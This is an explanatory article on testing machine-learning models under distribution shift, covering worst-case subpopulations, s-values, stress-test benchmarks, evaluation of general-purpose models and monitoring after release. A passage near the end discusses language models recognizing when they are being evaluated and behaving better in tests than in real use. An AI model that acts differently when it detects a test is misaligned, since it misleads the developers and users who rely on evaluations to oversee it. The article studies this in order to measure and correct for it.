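| Smallest share of patients, α | 100% | 80% | 60% | 40% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case error | 15% | 17.8% | 21.7% | 28% | 36% |

If the highest acceptable error is 25%, the curve crosses that limit at an α of about 48%. Li and colleagues call this crossing point a certificate of robustness, and a lower value is better. In this example, the model meets the limit only for age mixes that make up nearly half of the present patients, so the developer should not promise an error of at most 25% to a clinic for the elderly.

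### Shifts along named variables

A worst subpopulation can differ from the original data in many ways at once. A tester who wants to know how a model performs when doctors order more blood tests does not want the patients' ages to change too. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2020), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, let the tester name the variables that may shift and those that must keep their distribution. Their method selects the same share of cases at every value of the fixed variables, choosing those with the highest expected loss.

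One evaluation of this method used a model for diagnosing sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The model was trained on emergency patients at hospital A, where doctors ordered a certain lab test for 11% of patients. At hospital B, which had similar patients, they ordered it for 23%. The method held demographics and disease status fixed and let test ordering shift. In the 39% of hospital A's cases where the model performed worst under this shift, the ordering rate was also 23%, so its accuracy on those cases was used to predict its accuracy at hospital B. The actual accuracy there was about the same and well within the 95% confidence interval.

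That is good evidence that the method can work, but it comes from one hospital. Accuracy is also a weak measure because only 2.1% of hospital A's patients had sepsis, so a model that never diagnosed it would have been right 97.9% of the time. Li and colleagues also dispute the proof behind the estimator. They argue that the estimator does not fully correct for errors in the second model and the cut-off, in which case its confidence intervals may be unreliable.

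The curves helped identify unsafe conditions. Accuracy fell as the link between having sepsis and getting the test weakened, which suggests that the model would do worse at hospitals that test nearly everyone. However, Subbaswamy and colleagues caution that data from an emergency department cannot show how a model will perform in intensive care, because some events there never appear in the emergency data.

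The worst case can be implausible even when some variables are held fixed. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) describes a simulated hospital that tests 73% of sick patients and 27% of healthy ones. Suppose an evaluator looks for the 20% of patients in each group on whom the model performs worst. More than 20% of the sick are untested, and more than 20% of the healthy are tested. The worst cases can therefore consist entirely of untested sick patients and tested healthy ones, a pattern no real hospital would follow.

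Thams and colleagues instead describe each shift with a few numbers that the tester can limit. One might be a change in the log-odds of ordering a test, where the log-odds of a probability p is log(p/(1 − p)). Adding 1 to everyone's log-odds raises the testing rate to 88% for the sick and 50% for the healthy. The tester can then reweight the existing cases to match these rates. A tested healthy patient gets a weight of 0.50/0.27 ≈ 1.9, and an untested one gets 0.50/0.73 ≈ 0.7. A second number can let the log-odds change by different amounts for the sick and the healthy, within a limit that doctors consider realistic.

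Searching for the worst shift can make a model look less accurate than it is, because the weighted estimates are noisy and the search tends to pick shifts whose estimates happen to be low. Thams and colleagues showed this with synthetic faces, for which they knew the true accuracy under every shift. The shifts concerned 31 probabilities, such as how often older women are bald. A classifier was 91.2% accurate on the original distribution. Under the shifts found by searching over weighted estimates, its estimated accuracy averaged 82.1%, but its true accuracy averaged 88.9%.

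Their own method approximates the loss by a quadratic function of the shift, which is less noisy and works well for small shifts. It found shifts that were actually more harmful, under which the model's true accuracy was 87.4% and its estimated accuracy was 86.3%. Whatever the search method, the tester should re-estimate the loss under the chosen shift on cases the search did not use.

### The smallest shift that reverses a conclusion

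Instead of fixing a range and finding the worst loss, a tester can fix a conclusion and ask how small a shift would overturn it. Gupta and Rothenhäusler (2021), in *The s-value*, measure this with KL divergence. For a conclusion that depends on whether the mean of some quantity Z is above or below zero, the s-value is

$$s = \max_{P:\ \mathbb{E}_P[Z]=0} e^{-\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_{\text{train}})} = \min_{\lambda}\ \mathbb{E}_{P_{\text{train}}}\big[e^{\lambda Z}\big]$$

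An s-value near 1 means that a tiny shift can bring the mean to zero, while a value of 0 means that no reweighting of the existing data can do so.

The earlier comparison of models A and B on 400 examples makes a simple case. Only A was right on 20 examples and only B on 10. Let Z be 1 for the first kind, −1 for the second and 0 for the other 370. Then

$$s = \min_\lambda\big(0.925 + 0.05\,e^{\lambda} + 0.025\,e^{-\lambda}\big) = 0.925 + 2\sqrt{0.05 \times 0.025} \approx 0.996$$

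The closest distribution that produces a tie gives each kind of disagreement a share of about 3.6%, so a shift that few people would notice would eliminate A's lead.

The s-value can also be computed for shifts in only one variable. In the two-group example, model 1 leads by 4 points on group A and trails by 40 on group B. If only the group shares can change, the s-value is 0.986, and the two models tie when B's share rises from 5% to 9%.

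Gupta and Rothenhäusler suggest treating s-values above 0.6 as a sign of instability, though they expect people to use them mainly for ranking. The threshold works poorly for comparing similar models. If A had won all 30 disagreements, the s-value would still be 0.925, because the models tie on any population in which they never disagree.

A single-variable s-value can also show what information to collect. In one example, a researcher has data on a job programme in New York and wants to predict its effect in Boston, where the programme has not run. If the effect is sensitive to age, the average age of Boston's job seekers is worth finding out. The researcher can then reweight the New York data to match that average, changing the distribution as little as possible. This requires a published statistic about the target but no individual records.

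### Justifying the range

Every worst-case figure depends on the range, so the tester has to defend the range with evidence from outside the test data. One source of evidence is the size of the groups the developer wants to protect. In the warfarin data, Li and colleagues wanted good performance for patients of every race aged 50 or over. The smallest of these groups made up 5% of the data, so they suggest an α of 5%. Another source is past variation. If testing rates at twenty hospitals run from 8% to 30%, a range of 5% to 35% is easy to defend for a similar hospital, but it would be a poor guide to testing rates in a pandemic.

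Thams and colleagues warn that if the chosen shifts omit an important real change, the estimated worst-case loss will be too low, giving false confidence. A test report should therefore list the variables that the tester held fixed as well as those that could shift.

A model's loss at one shift size is a poor guide to its loss at others. In the experiment with faces, quadrupling the largest allowed shift increased the average drop in accuracy from 3.8 to 23 percentage points. Jeong and Namkoong recommend reporting results for several values of α when nobody can defend a single choice. On a plot of loss against shift size, each hospital can find its own position and see how close it is to a steep rise. Plotting two models together also shows where their ranking changes.

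The plot should include confidence intervals, because the estimate rests on fewer cases as the shift grows. The worst 5% of 10,000 cases is only 500, and a second model trained on so few bad examples may smooth out their high losses and underestimate the loss.

### Stress tests and accuracy on the line

Reweighting and resampling, which draws a new test set with different proportions of the same cases, use only cases that the tester already has. To test on new kinds of input, developers build stress-test sets. CIFAR-10-C, for example, applies 19 kinds of corruption, such as fog and noise, to small photographs. Other sets use images from a new source or render objects under different lighting. Each set represents one possible shift, so its usefulness for an unknown target depends on whether success on one shift predicts success on another.

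In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) plotted the accuracy of more than 3,000 models on new data against their accuracy on a random hold-out. They transformed the accuracies with Φ⁻¹, which later studies of agreement between networks also used. On many distribution shifts, the models fell almost exactly on a line.

| Training data and shift | R² of the line |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to a replicated test set (CIFAR-10.2) | 0.997 |
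| ImageNet to a replicated test set (ImageNet-v2) | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 to photographs with fog | 0.990 |
| Satellite images, to later years and the worst region | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras at new places, pretrained models | 0.88 |
| Wildlife cameras at new places, models trained from scratch | 0.54 |
| CIFAR-10 to photographs with random noise | 0.44 |

The line relating models' accuracy on a random hold-out from the training distribution to their accuracy on the target usually lies below y = x, so models lose accuracy on the target but mostly keep their order. When several targets each have such a line, a model that does well on one tends to do well on the others, and a random hold-out is enough to rank the models.

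A simple theory shows how a line can arise. Suppose each class is a round cloud of points in many dimensions, and the shift moves the clouds closer together and pushes them in a random direction. In many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to the direction any given linear model uses, so the push has little effect. The smaller gap reduces every linear model's accuracy by the same proportion on the transformed scale. If the gap shrinks to 70% of its original size, a model with 95% accuracy falls to about 87% and one with 99% falls to about 95%.

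The argument requires a shift that is unrelated to what the models learned. The line can disappear when an adversary who knows the models chooses the direction of the shift, but it can also disappear without an adversary. In Camelyon17, models with 95% accuracy on the hold-out had accuracies from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on tissue slides from a new hospital.

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) disputes the reassuring interpretation of these lines. Many benchmarks are meant to test whether models rely on spurious correlations, which help on the training distribution but fail elsewhere. The paper derives conditions under which a shift reveals such reliance, and proves that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. A benchmark with a strong line therefore cannot show whether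 removing spurious correlations helps. Most of the popular benchmarks examined in the paper had a strong line.

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) illustrates the danger with a model for detecting collapsed lungs on X-rays. Many of the ill patients in the model's data already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tubes can do well at any hospital whose X-rays show the same pattern, and results from several such hospitals would form a neat line when plotted. The model would still fail on untreated patients, who are the ones who need the diagnosis.

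The critique concerns which shifts a benchmark should contain and does not contradict the measurements of Miller and colleagues. Their linear trends offer some reassurance to a developer who expects new cameras and weather. A developer who suspects that the model relies on a shortcut needs a test set in which the shortcut fails, such as X-rays of untreated patients.

Noisy labels can also destroy the line, so its absence does not prove that a benchmark is a good test of shortcuts. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can even make the correlation negative. Models that fit the noise more closely may then look better on the hold-out and do worse on new data.

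A line can also hide failures within a test set. A new model that gains 6 points on 60% of the target cases and loses 4 on the rest still gains 2 points overall. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard test sets for subsets on which better hold-out accuracy predicts worse accuracy on the new data, and found some that contained more than half of the test set. According to MIT LIDS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics*, some chest X-ray models that improved overall did worse on patients with an enlarged heart or conditions of the lining around the lungs. Such a search will find some subsets by chance, so a tester should confirm the pattern with models not used in the search.

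### Models that people can ask anything

The target is especially unclear for general-purpose AI models, because it is whatever their users will ask. A test on well-formed tasks may be a poor guide to performance in harder conditions. *When Charts Deceive Web Agents* (2026) gave web agents, which carry out tasks in a browser, the same tasks with normal charts and with misleading ones. An agent's accuracy with normal charts had almost no correlation (−0.07) with the share of its solved tasks that it could still solve with misleading charts. Even the agents that retained the largest share failed about 40% of the tasks they had solved with normal charts.

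Developers can get closer to the target by building tests from real requests. In *WildBench* (2025), Lin, Deng and colleagues selected 1,024 challenging tasks from more than a million logged chatbot conversations. The tasks are realistic, but the selection favours hard ones, so the average score does not estimate how often ordinary users get a good answer. Estimating that would require a random sample of requests, or known selection probabilities to reweight the scores.

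Even a random sample of logs represents the users of an earlier model. People stop asking for things that a model does badly and start asking for more once it improves, so a new model may change its own target distribution. Logs also contain private information, and removing the most sensitive conversations can leave out the medical and legal requests where errors matter most.

Asking each question once is not enough either, because these models can give different answers to the same question or to close variants of it. A reliability test should therefore repeat each question, reword it in ways that don't change the right answer, and give credit only if every answer is right.

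The gap between this stricter score and the single-try score depends on whether the errors are random or repeat on the same questions. If a model has an independent 97% chance of being right on each try, it will answer about 86% of questions correctly all five times. If it always fails only the same 3% of questions, it will score 97% on both measures. The two models have the same single-try score, but a user who relies on the answer every day will notice the difference.

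A model may also behave differently when its input looks like a test. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from tests and real use, and had models sort them. Given one item from a test and one from real use, the best model would rate the test item as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. The system card for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026), as quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, reported more signs that the model had detected it was being evaluated.

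If a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test, its test results are a biased sample of its behaviour in use. Suppose a model acts improperly in 1% of the cases it treats as tests and 5% of all others. If it treats 80% of test cases and 10% of real ones as tests, the measured rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.8%, while the rate in use is 0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 5% = 4.6%. Adding more test cases of the same kind would make the 1.8% estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 4.6%.

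Test recognition also distorts comparisons between versions. If an earlier version treated only 60% of the test cases as tests and was otherwise identical, its measured rate would have been 2.6%, and the newer version would appear to have improved even though its behaviour in use was the same. Developers should therefore report signs of test recognition next to the scores and compare the test results with a reviewed random sample of real use.

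### Monitoring after release

Once people use the model, the developer can collect data from the target. For each prediction, the developer should log the time, the model version, the output and its confidence, and where the input came from. Without the model version, a change in the model can look like a change in the target. The log should also include the input, or a summary if privacy rules forbid keeping the original. Later corrections by users and the true outcome, if it becomes known, should be added to the same record.

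The worst-case analysis shows what to monitor. For the sepsis model, the testing rate is easy to track weekly. If the developer evaluated the model at rates from 5% to 35% and a hospital reaches 45%, the published results no longer cover that hospital, even if nobody has noticed an error yet. Other early signals are changes in the frequency of each predicted label, falling confidence, and more inputs that resemble nothing in the test set. With twenty signals and a 5% false alarm rate for each, about one will go off at each check even when nothing has changed, so after an alarm the developer should label some inputs before retraining the model.

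None of these signals can reveal a change in the relation between inputs and labels if the inputs stay the same, but regularly labelling a random sample can. With 100 labels a week and a true error of 10%, the weekly error estimate has a standard error of 3 points, which is too large to identify a rise to 15% reliably. Pooling four weeks of labels reduces the standard error to 1.5 points, which makes such a rise fairly clear. A developer who cannot wait a month needs more labels each week.

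Complaints and corrections help reveal problems but are poor estimates of the error rate, since users report only the errors they notice. Outcomes can also mislead. If a sepsis warning leads a doctor to give antibiotics early and the patient never becomes seriously ill, the correct warning may look like a false alarm in the record.

If only the group shares change, the developer can at first reweight the old test set instead of building a new one. With 950 examples of group A and 50 of group B, reweighting to a target with 20% B gives an effective sample size of about 680. At 50% B it falls to 190, and collecting more examples of B becomes worthwhile. The developer should rebuild the test set immediately if the target includes inputs missing from the set, if the rule for a correct answer has changed, or if test questions have leaked into the training data. A clear difference between the audited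 error rate and the rate estimated from the test set is also a good reason to rebuild, even if the cause is not yet known.

When the new set is ready, the developer should run the current model on both the old set and the new one. Otherwise, if the next model scores 4 points lower than the last, nobody will know whether the model got worse or the test got harder.
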